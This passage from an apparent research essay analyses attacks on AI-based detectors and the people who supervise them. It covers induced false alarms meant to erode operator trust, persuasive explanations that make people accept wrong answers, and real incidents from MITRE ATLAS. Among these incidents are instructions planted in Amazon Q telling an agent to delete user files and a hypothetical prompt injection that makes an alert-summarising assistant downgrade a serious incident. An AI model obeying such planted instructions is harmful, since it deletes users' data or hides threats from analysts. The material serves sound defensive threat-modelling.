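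If those rates applied to the company in the example, its analysts would receive about 26 false alarms a day instead of 260, along with 2.5 to 3.1 of the 4.5 real threats. The detector would again be worth running, but its net benefit of about $1,900 to $2,500 a day would still be far below the original $4,210. The attacker would have caused the company to miss up to two more threats a day.

Limiting what the model may dismiss helps. Canale tested a system that sends the most serious alerts straight to people and lets Gemini 4 dismiss others only when it is very confident. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any detected attacks in the first three simulations, but it lost four detected attacks in the next three simulations.

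Requiring the AI to gather more evidence can also reduce its errors. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that five common ways of using a language model each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. The models often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that an alert was harmless. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

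That workload was low in the test because 18% of the alerts were related to attacks. Most of the harmless alerts came from routine activity, such as successful email logins, and nobody had designed them to look like threats. Induced false alarms would probably be harder to dismiss, and each one that reached an analyst would still cost $20 to review.

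## Whether operators stop relying on a system that raises false alarms

An attacker can flood a detector with false alarms but can't control how the operator responds. Psychologists studied how people react to unreliable alarms long before anyone attacked an AI system, and most of the alarms they studied went wrong by accident. Students in a laboratory reacted strongly to false alarms, while air traffic controllers at work hardly reacted.

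### Trust, reliance and disuse

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a detector's alerts or letting it monitor a camera feed with no person watching.

Trust and reliance can differ because other factors affect whether an attitude becomes an intention and then an action. A guard may trust a gun detector but be too busy to open its alerts, or think it is useless but answer every alert because the school requires it. A survey showing that operators trust a detector less is therefore weak evidence that they will switch it off. Researchers also define trust in different ways. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, quotes a definition of trust as people's willingness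 to accept AI and believe its suggestions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

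Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is. But switching off a detector is disuse only if the detector would still be useful, and one flooded with false alarms may not be.

### Students with an unreliable alarm

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

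One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Time to respond when a true alarm sounded | Sensitivity to failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds (same failures, no alarm) | 3.03 |
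| Always right | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

Sensitivity measures how well the students distinguished failures from safe readings. Students who received false alarms were slower and less accurate than students who worked without an alarm.

The students still paid attention to the alarm. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, and their slow responses suggest they checked the gauge before deciding. An attacker trying to get something past them would have gained about a second's delay and a small chance of being missed.

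The false alarms also affected what the students did when the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so while it was silent they could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. But they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect alarm did, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses had a narrower effect, since students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge more but responded to the alarm as quickly as those with the perfect one.

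Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower people's opinion of the whole device more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss. The system that raised false alarms also interrupted the students more often, sounding 72 times in 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect alarm.

Each group had only eight students, and one was dropped from the analysis. The students could not switch the alarm off, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have. Failures in the experiment were also far more common than guns in a school or break-ins on a network.

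### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic control has an alarm that warns when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records for 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, almost the same share as in the student experiment (32 of 72).

Wickens and colleagues did not find more unanswered or late responses to true alerts at air traffic control centres with more false alerts, although the share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%. Both would be expected if false alarms had taught controllers to ignore the system. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the extra ones were true. According to the companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*,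 aircraft did not come too close more often at those centres either.

Controllers often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. They were already watching the radar and used the alert as a backup, so they learned little from a false one. The students, by contrast, had to interpret a difficult reading while doing something else, and a guard responsible for thousands of cameras can't watch them all. False alarms will probably do the most damage where the operator can't easily check the situation independently. Wickens and colleagues found some support for this, since controllers complied less with the system when a conflict was hard to visualise.

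Other air traffic studies found higher rates of unhelpful alerts but provide less evidence on controllers' reactions. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at centres that handle aircraft between airports. They based the estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so it is hard to distinguish nuisances from real warnings that controllers ignored.

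*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. The paper raises the possibility that controllers will start to disregard other warnings that use the same sound. If they did, an attacker could make them less likely to heed one alarm by setting off another. However, the alerts in this case came only about once a day.

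### Security analysts and hospital staff

Analysts in security operations centres face far more false alarms than the controllers in Wickens and colleagues' study. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), intrusion detectors often have false-alarm rates above 95%, and analysts have to evaluate hundreds or thousands of false alarms. Dhananjeyan and U cite a 2022 paper with "99% false positives" in its title, but that paper is a qualitative study of analysts' views, and the 99% is not a measured rate.

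Researchers know less about how these alarms affect analysts. *Cry Wolf* notes that few quantitative experiments on analysts had been published, and provides a test platform and a set of real alarms to make such experiments easier. Six years later, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) plans a study with 25 graduate students and 15 working practitioners but leaves it for future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethical approval.

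Analysts can also leave alerts unreviewed because they are overloaded, even if they trust the detector. Ndichu and colleagues treat unreviewed alerts as a sign of fatigue. But if a team can review 300 alerts a day and an attacker raises the total to 1,000, at least 70% will go unreviewed even if the analysts trust every alert. Hiring more analysts or reviewing alerts automatically would help with overload, but wouldn't persuade analysts who have decided the detector is useless.

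Wickens and colleagues did not find a causal link between false alarms and ignored alarms in air traffic control, but they describe earlier research as having found one in hospitals. A nurse with several patients is like the guard with too many cameras. She can check a patient after each alarm, but she can't watch them all constantly, the way a controller watches the radar.

High false-alarm rates don't always lead to a shutdown. Baltimore County's schools, for example, kept their gun detector despite its many false alarms.

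### Trust as a gate between the model and the decision

Most research on attacks counts an attack as successful once the model gives the wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is only halfway when a person makes the final decision. In their model, the operator first decides whether to trust the AI and then judges whether its output looks right, which gives four outcomes:

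| | Output looks right | Output looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator trusts the AI | The operator adopts the output | A backup procedure takes over |
| Operator doesn't trust the AI | The operator checks and accepts the output | The operator's own judgment replaces it |

The attacker needs the wrong output to look right. The level of trust matters because it determines how closely the operator checks. After each task, the operator's reliance on the AI changes:

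new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest rating

The latest rating depends on how well the AI seemed to do, the operator's self-confidence, the risk and difficulty of the task, and the time available. The weight α determines how much past experience counts. Suppose α is 0.8, reliance starts at 0.8, and the operator trusts the AI whenever reliance is at least 0.7. An obvious error rated 0.2 lowers reliance to 0.68, so the operator makes the next decision alone.

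A simplified example shows why the timing of attacks matters. The AI is wrong on 20% of ordinary tasks and the operator on 10%. An attack always works when the operator trusts the AI and never works otherwise. After each attack, successful or not, the operator decides alone for the next two tasks and then trusts the AI again.

| Tasks attacked, out of ten | Expected share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
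| None | 20% |
| First | 26% |
| Last | 28% |
| First and second | 25% |
| First and last | 34% |
| First, fourth, seventh and tenth | 46% |
| All ten | 19% |

Attacking every task leads to slightly fewer errors than not attacking at all, because the operator takes over after the first task and is more accurate than the AI. Spacing out the attacks lets the operator's trust recover between them.

In Fan and colleagues' simulation of ten tasks, the attacker did best with two attacks, and further attacks either added nothing or made the result worse for the attacker. The example suggests that the best number of attacks depends on how quickly people forgive an error. The simulation had no human participants, and the attacker knew exactly how the operator's trust would change, which a real attacker would have to guess.

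An attacker who wants to hide something needs the operator to keep trusting the system, so they should attack rarely, preferably when the operator is in a hurry. To get the system switched off, an attacker instead needs to cause frequent, obvious errors. The harm from a shutdown depends on how well the operator does without the system. In the example, the operator does better without the AI, but a school that turned off its gun detector could not realistically watch every camera.

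### Persuading people to trust wrong answers

An attacker who wants to hide something can also try to increase the operator's trust in a wrong answer. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that summarises security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will read, causing it to downgrade a serious incident and not pass it on to an analyst. If an analyst did look, a convincing explanation from the assistant could persuade them to close the case.

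In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. They assumed an attacker who can change the explanation but not the answer, for example by altering the assistant's instructions or rewriting its text before the user sees it.

The study's 205 participants came from a US university and an online labour market. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. A language model wrote the explanations in a range of styles, and the researchers removed those that seemed least trustworthy.

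Participants said the explanation was the main reason for their rating in about 65% of cases. In those cases, wrong answers scored 4.53 on average and right answers 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, so participants could to some extent tell right answers from wrong ones.

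| Questions | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

In medicine and business, participants trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. The most persuasive explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, as an expert might, while flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. An analyst reading a report on unfamiliar malware may be in a similar position to a participant facing a hard medical question, since neither can easily check the answer.

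But the experiment doesn't show how much of this trust the explanations created. Fan and colleagues had no group that saw wrong answers with plain explanations, and participants might have trusted the wrong answers nearly as much in that case. They also measured only stated trust, since participants did not have to act on the answers and had nothing to lose from a mistake.

### Whether trust recovers after errors

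In the same experiment, average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end as errors accumulated, although boredom could explain some of the decline. Trust ratings were almost the same after a wrong answer as after a right one.

Most participants' general trust in AI changed little, even though three quarters of the answers had been wrong. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way. The procedure, as described, never told participants which answers were wrong, and people can't lose trust over errors they don't notice. An attacker who wants to erode an operator's trust therefore needs errors the operator can recognise. Operators can usually recognise a false alarm as soon as somebody checks it.

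Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row, and rose from 4.2 to more than 5.8 over a similar run without detections. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers counted an attack as detected when a participant gave a rating of 1 to 3. Anyone with ten detections in a row had just given ten low ratings, and may simply have been a distrustful person who then gave another. The figures do not establish that good performance repairs trust.

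### Why both kinds of attack damage calibration

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. A persuasive explanation for a wrong answer directly produces overtrust.

Induced false alarms are more complicated because they make the alerts less reliable. An analyst who trusts each alert less during a flood of false alarms is well calibrated. The distrust becomes miscalibrated when it outlasts the flood or spreads to parts of the system that still work well. The students who kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent showed this kind of spread, since their alarm never missed a real problem.

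Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trusting each part of a system according to how well that part works. A detector could help by showing its track record for each type of alert, so that an analyst who sees hundreds of false alarms about email can still take an alert about stolen passwords seriously. Telling operators only that the system is 95% accurate would not help them decide which alerts to believe.

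### Accidental errors and deliberate attacks

People who suspect that somebody is causing the errors may react differently, because they have a reason to keep the detector on. Neither the experiment with students nor the studies of controllers included an attacker who set off alarms on purpose. The RedHerring test used deliberate false alarms, but its readers couldn't turn the detector off.

Such evidence is scarce partly because few researchers study attacks and people together. Fan and colleagues (2025) searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They narrowed the list with software before reading, so they may have missed some, but the number would still be small.

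The existing evidence suggests that a flood of false alarms is more likely to make operators check alarms slowly and carelessly than to make them switch the system off. Researchers could test this directly by sending induced false alarms to working analysts for several weeks and letting them change the detector's threshold or switch it off. Warning only half of the analysts that the alarms might be deliberate would show whether suspecting an attack makes them more likely to keep using the detector.

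## What recorded attackers have wanted

Most recorded criminals who attack AI systems want money. In the records, they get past detectors more often than they cause damage through a malfunction, and no incident is clearly an attempt to wear down an operator's trust. But the records are small and uneven, and most of the attacks in them were tests by researchers.

### Incidents in the ATLAS catalogue

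The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 68 case studies, of which MITRE labels 50 as exercises and 18 as incidents. The exercises are mostly tests and demonstrations by researchers. Researchers also carried out one of the incidents, in which they found that a misconfigured server let anyone register for access to the private code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

The table sorts the other 17 incidents by the attacker's apparent goal, based on MITRE's description of each case. Each incident counts once, under the goal that fits best.

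| Apparent goal | Before 2024 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting something past an AI detector | 3 | 2 |
| Causing damage through a malfunction | 1 | 1 |
| Eroding an operator's trust | 0 | 0 |
| Stealing data, models, computing power or access | 2 | 4 |
| Using an AI system as a tool for something else | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the 17 incidents, and seven of the ten since 2024, are thefts or misuse, which Comiter's list leaves out. In one, somebody published a copy of an email tool for AI agents under the name of a real company, Postmark. Once the copy had more than 1,000 downloads a week, they released a new version that secretly copied every email to them.

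The two malfunction cases are less clear than the table suggests. In March 2016, users of the message board 4chan taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and abusive messages. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours, which is the outcome an attack on operator trust aims for. But MITRE describes the attackers' intent as defacing the bot, and nothing in its account suggests they wanted it shut down.

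In the other case, from July 2025, somebody slipped instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The instructions told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but they don't show why the attacker wanted this. Amazon said a syntax error kept the code from running.

None of the 68 cases involves a road vehicle, although researchers often study attacks on cars. At least seven of the exercises were attempts to get past detectors of malware, spam or faces. No case description mentions an attacker flooding people with false alarms.

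### Changes made by hand

MITRE grades a technique's maturity by the evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a feasible technique as one that has worked in research, a demonstrated technique as one that has worked in a security exercise or against a realistic system, and a realized technique as one that has been used by a real attacker in an incident.

Evading an AI model has the top grade, but the ways of preparing an altered input differ:

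| How the attacker prepares the input | Grade |
|---|---|
| Changes it by hand | Realized |
| Calculates the change with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Calculates the change from the model's answers | Demonstrated |
| Designs the change on a substitute model | Demonstrated |
| Adds the trigger for a planted backdoor | Demonstrated |

Apruzzese and co-authors made a similar point in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would affect a model's score, so an attacker can use it to choose the most effective changes.

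The logs of a commercial phishing detector included pages whose makers, according to MITRE, had apparently altered company logos by hand so that image classifiers wouldn't recognise them. This fooled the model that looked for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector, such as one that looks for login forms, still flagged the pages.

MITRE's grades are sometimes out of date. It grades deepfake phishing as only feasible, although the same entry links to reports of frauds that cost companies $25 million and $35 million. The equally low grade for flooding a system with junk detections is therefore weak evidence that nobody has done it. MITRE (2026) has moved to monthly releases, which may make the grades more current.

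### The $77 million tax fraud

The best-known incident in ATLAS is a fraud that began in 2018 against a face-recognition check used by the tax office in Shanghai. According to MITRE, two people bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, then used software to turn the photographs into videos with realistic movements such as blinking. They used modified phones to feed the videos to the face check in place of live camera footage. This let them register accounts in other people's names and send out fake tax invoices.

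A leaflet, MITRE (2023), says the attack caused "losses of over $77 million", and the catalogue says the pair collected that much. The figure is probably the value of the fake invoices instead. Prosecutors put that value at 500 million yuan, or about $76.2 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. ID Tech also describes the figure as the value of the invoices.

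A company buys a fake invoice to pay less tax by claiming an expense it never had, so the seller earns less than the invoice's face value. If the sellers charged 2% of the invoices' face value, they would have made 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. If every buyer deducted the full amount from profits taxed at 25%, the government would have lost 125 million yuan, or about $19 million. The 2% is only an illustration, but the South China Morning Post says the group made "millions of yuan", which is far less than the invoices' face value.

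The people who beat the face check may also have been selling a service. The journalist Yuan (2021) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the defendants made videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths to get invoice fraudsters past a government platform. They used the same method to get other people past checks in payment, security and shopping apps, and a court convicted them of violating personal-information law. If this is the same case, the attackers wanted payment from their customers, and each customer had a different use for the false identity.

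### A fraud with wigs

A man in the United States got past a similar check with much simpler equipment. From October 2020 to December 2021 he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen identities. ID.me, the company that verified applicants for the state, compared a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. He made fake licences with the victims' details and pictures of himself in various wigs, and wore the matching wig for each selfie. He collected at least $3.4 million, and a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

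In both frauds, the face matching may have worked correctly. The selfie and the licence showed the same man, and the tax office's system received a video made from the right person's photograph. The failures were in accepting a forged licence and a video that didn't come from a live camera, so a model better at comparing faces would not have helped in either case.

### Whether a stronger model is worth the cost

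Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't respond to such risks by building models that resist altered inputs. They found limited evidence of real attacks, and they say that changing another part of the system is often a better defence. In the tax fraud, for example, the developers could have checked that the video came from the phone's own camera.

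Resistant models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare the cost of this lost accuracy with the cost of successful attacks. Their equation implies that a company breaks even when the loss of accuracy is:

z = k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p)

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- k is how many times more a successful attack costs than an ordinary error.

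The equation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. For a model that is 95% accurate, it gives these results:

| Cost of a successful attack | Share of inputs that are attacks | Accuracy worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 1% | 0.95 percentage points |
| 100 times an ordinary error | 1% | 48 percentage points |
| 100 times an ordinary error | 0.001% | 0.1 percentage points |

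The first row is Raff and colleagues' example. The other two show how much the answer depends on the rate of attacks, which most companies don't know. The equation also leaves out the cost of training, and Raff and colleagues say training a resistant model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

Attacks and accidents are easily mixed up, even in this short list of real cases. In 2015, a user found that Google's software had labelled two Black people in his own photographs as "gorillas". Nobody had tried to fool the software, but the list describes the case as an attack by people trying to confuse it or find flaws in it.

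### What practitioners let outsiders do

An attack may be rare because few people want to carry it out, or because few have the access it requires. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build or run AI systems what outsiders can access. They compared the answers with the access researchers assume in six common types of attack, including poisoning, input attacks and model theft.

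All six types were possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed attackers could change a larger share of the training data than companies usually expose and send a model more queries than companies usually allow. Outsiders could generally either both query a model and see its answers or do neither.

Grosse and colleagues don't conclude that the systems are safe, because some attacks need little data and few queries. They recruited volunteers through social media, personal contacts and online groups, so the sample may not represent the whole industry. None of the six types of attack involves wearing out an operator with false alarms, so the survey provides little evidence of how often outsiders could do that.

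An attacker can also get around a query limit by opening more accounts. According to MITRE, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to send its model Claude 16 million queries, and had trained their own models on the answers. That averages about 670 queries per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped them, although Anthropic eventually noticed the pattern.

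### Cones on robotaxis

Some people who interfere with AI systems explain their reasons in public. In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. Each taxi stopped until somebody removed the cone. The group published videos and complained that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles and helped the police watch people. It also urged residents to send objections to the state regulator, which was about to vote on letting both companies expand their paid services.

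The activists therefore wanted the taxis to malfunction so that the public would distrust them. This differs from the loss of operator trust in Comiter's list, because the activists hoped to persuade residents and regulators. Waymo, the operator, called the campaign vandalism and kept its taxis running.

The regulator approved the expansion that August despite the cones. In October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its taxis hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

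Later acts against robotaxis had other motives. A crowd burned a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and people burned several in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. Neither group needed to fool the cars' software. In 2025 a prankster got about 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once, which tied up the cars even though they responded to the orders as intended.

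### Whether AI has made attacks cheaper

Lower costs could change which attacks are worth trying. If an attempt has a 10% chance of earning $1,000, it is profitable on average only if it costs less than $100. An attacker who spends a day's work on each attempt would probably look for a richer target, but an attacker whose AI agent does the work for $5 could attack thousands of small targets.

In the *Mutate to Bypass* tests, even the least successful of the small, freely downloadable models got malware past commercial security products in 43% of attempts when given the research the team had collected. If attempts are independent, that model would need two or three on average to succeed.

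These results show that such attacks no longer need a skilled programmer for every attempt. They don't show how much the cost has fallen since 2025, which would require testing older models or human attackers against the same products. MITRE's descriptions of real incidents don't help much either, since they rarely include what the attackers spent.

Some attackers sell tools and access to each other. In October 2024, researchers found a criminal group selling ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. A buyer wouldn't have to assemble the equipment that the Shanghai fraudsters used. Other criminals stole passwords for cloud services and sold access to the AI models hosted there, which lets some attackers use powerful models without paying the full price. The security company Sysdig estimated that unauthorised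 use of a single model could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day.

Defenders' costs have fallen too, since language models can review a flood of false alarms cheaply, although they wrongly dismiss some real attacks.

### What the records miss

An attacker who gets something past a detector triggers no alert. The altered phishing pages were found in a detector's logs, and other parts of the detector had caught them. Pages that fooled every part would have been much harder to find. Both face-check frauds came to light after large sums had changed hands, but someone who used the same trick once to open a single account might never appear in any record.

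Attacks that cause crashes are easier to notice than attacks that evade detection. Suppose attackers evade detectors 1,000 times and cause 20 crashes, and investigators recognise 1% of the evasions and half of the crashes as attacks. The records would then contain ten of each, although evasion was 50 times as common. Evasion outnumbers damaging malfunctions in ATLAS despite this bias, so the real gap is probably larger. However, ATLAS depends partly on submissions from security companies, which are more likely to see malware than a strange car accident.

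Attacks on trust are probably the hardest to recognise, because an owner who switches off an alarm after a month of false alerts will usually blame the product. Even a careful investigator may find the false alarms but not the motive, as in the one incident in the table with an unclear goal. In 2020 the security company McAfee noticed that somebody had uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, which security companies use to share suspicious files. Many of the copies no longer ran, but several companies' products still classified them as ransomware. Nobody has identified the uploader, who may have wanted to make detectors less reliable, hide a real attack among the copies or just test a tool.

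Operators could make such attacks easier to find by recording why they switched off a detector or raised its threshold, and keeping the alerts that led to the decision. An investigator could then check whether the false alarms came from a few accounts, or stopped as soon as the detector was off.

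## How the goal determines the threat model

Defenders rarely learn what a past attacker wanted, but they can consider each goal an attacker might have. For each goal, they can work out which errors to worry about, how many of those errors the attacker would need, and whether fooling the AI is the easiest way to get the result.

### Seven questions about an attacker

For an AI system that people supervise, a defender can build a threat model by answering seven questions:

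1. What outcome does the attacker want?
2. Which error by the system would produce it?
3. How often must that error happen?
4. Who must not notice, and what must they not notice?
5. What access does the attacker need?
6. Is there an easier way to get the same outcome?
7. How would the attacker measure success?

The answers differ for the AI gun alarm's three attackers: a prankster, a gun smuggler and a saboteur.

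| Question | Prankster | Smuggler | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Police confront somebody harmless | The gun gets inside | The owner stops using the alarm |
| Error | A false alarm | A miss | False alarms |
| How often | Once | In every image that shows the gun | Again and again, perhaps for weeks |
| Who must not notice | The reviewer must not see that the alarm is false | Nobody may notice the gun, including guards | Nobody may notice that one person is behind the alarms |
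| Access | One appearance in front of a camera | A way to test disguises beforehand | Regular appearances in front of the cameras |
| Easier route | A hoax call to the police | A bag, or a door without a camera | Damaging the cameras |
| Measure of success | Chance of a police response | Chance of a whole visit without an alert | Time until the owner gives up |

The prankster and the saboteur both cause false alarms, but the prankster needs the reviewer to believe them. The saboteur needs the reviewer to recognise them as false, because an alarm that people believe makes the detector look useful. Careful review therefore stops many pranks, but the saboteur can still wear out the reviewer with repeated false alarms.

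*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Defenders may still keep some things secret if they are easy to replace and nobody can work them out from the system's answers. The alarm's threshold is a poor secret by that standard, because anyone who sees what sets the alarm off can estimate it.

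In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe tests with full access to AI systems that had millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every component. The researchers suggest that a system stop giving answers after it receives several wrong inputs. This would hinder a smuggler who keeps coming back to test disguises, but it would help a saboteur who wants an alarm to stop responding.

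The sixth question helps testers avoid testing the wrong thing. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that if an attacker has an easier method that doesn't depend on an AI error, research on such errors may miss something important about the system's security. The smuggler can put the gun in a bag, so a test that tries only patterned clothing omits the most likely attempt.

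### The three objectives side by side

We can write the objectives in terms of the detector's threshold T and its score s(x) for an image x. Suppose each attacker has a trick that works in 30% of attempts. For the smuggler, an attempt is one complete walk past the cameras.

| Attacker | Objective | What the 30% trick achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Maximise P(alarm) × P(police respond to the alarm) × H | A 97% chance of at least one alarm in ten attempts |
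| Smuggler | Keep the highest of s(x₁), …, s(xₙ) at or below T | A 70% chance of setting off the alarm on the one walk that matters |
| Saboteur | Get s(x) above T for at least K harmless events | 30 false alarms from about 100 attempts |

- P is a probability, and H is the average harm when police respond.
- x₁ to xₙ are all the images that show the gun.
- K is the number of false alarms it takes before the owner switches the alarm off. Nobody knows K in advance, including the owner.

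The same trick is therefore excellent for the prankster, poor for the smuggler, and slow but usable for the saboteur. If human reviewers pass only a third of the false alarms on to the police, the prankster's chance of getting a police response within ten attempts falls to 65%. A single detection is enough to spoil the smuggler's attack, as it is for someone trying to hide a road sign from a car.

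Fan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model of attacks on people who work with an AI. They normally score an attacker by the average error over a series of decisions. For an attacker who has to corrupt every decision, they multiply the errors instead, so a single correct decision brings the score to zero.

The saboteur's K depends on which harmless events set the alarm off. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to identify birds in photographs with help from a model that was 96% accurate. The researchers then attacked the model on some of the photographs, and trust and reliance fell more when those were photographs that people found easy. It made no significant difference whether the model named a random wrong bird or the least likely one.

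The researchers also built a program that estimates a person's current trust and attacks only when the expected loss of trust outweighs drawbacks such as the risk of exposure. It worked better for the attacker than the simpler strategies they compared it with. If guards react as the bird-watchers did, an alarm over a cat in plain view would reduce their trust in the gun detector more than one over a blurred shape in the dark.

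### Most attackers don't need invisible changes

Many researchers test defences by making tiny changes to images. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with much the same rules: the attacker receives a random image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. They then looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only by making a change people can't see. They found no compelling example, although they could easily illustrate four less restricted kinds of attack.

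| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate who crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks normal to people nearby | A banned visitor who disguises his face while guards watch the entrance |
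| Any input that does a certain job | Spam that has to advertise something, or malware that has to run |
| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

An attacker who can't manage a subtle change can often succeed with an obvious one. The pirate's viewers don't mind an obvious change as long as they can enjoy the match, the smuggler can wear anything that doesn't make the guards suspicious, and the saboteur can stage almost any harmless scene. A subtle change can still be useful because it may take longer to discover and is easier to deny.

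Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the altered stop sign. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and always stops the car from reading it. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Many defences against tiny changes make this attack easier because they increase errors on unaltered inputs. If such a defence raised the gun alarm's miss rate for undisguised guns from 2% to 5%, a smuggler carrying one would get through two and a half times as often.

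Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for a model that reads handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it while staying within a limit on how much each pixel could change. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically needed six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model.

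Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after examining deployed systems. Most of the relevant attackers couldn't make tiny changes to the model's input, but they also didn't have to keep their changes small. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

### What worst-case tests still reveal

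Carlini and colleagues accept that tests that make tiny changes to inputs don't match real threats well, and that passing one doesn't make a model safe against realistic attacks. But they argue that a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for comparing models built to resist attacks, likewise calls resistance to tiny changes necessary but not sufficient.

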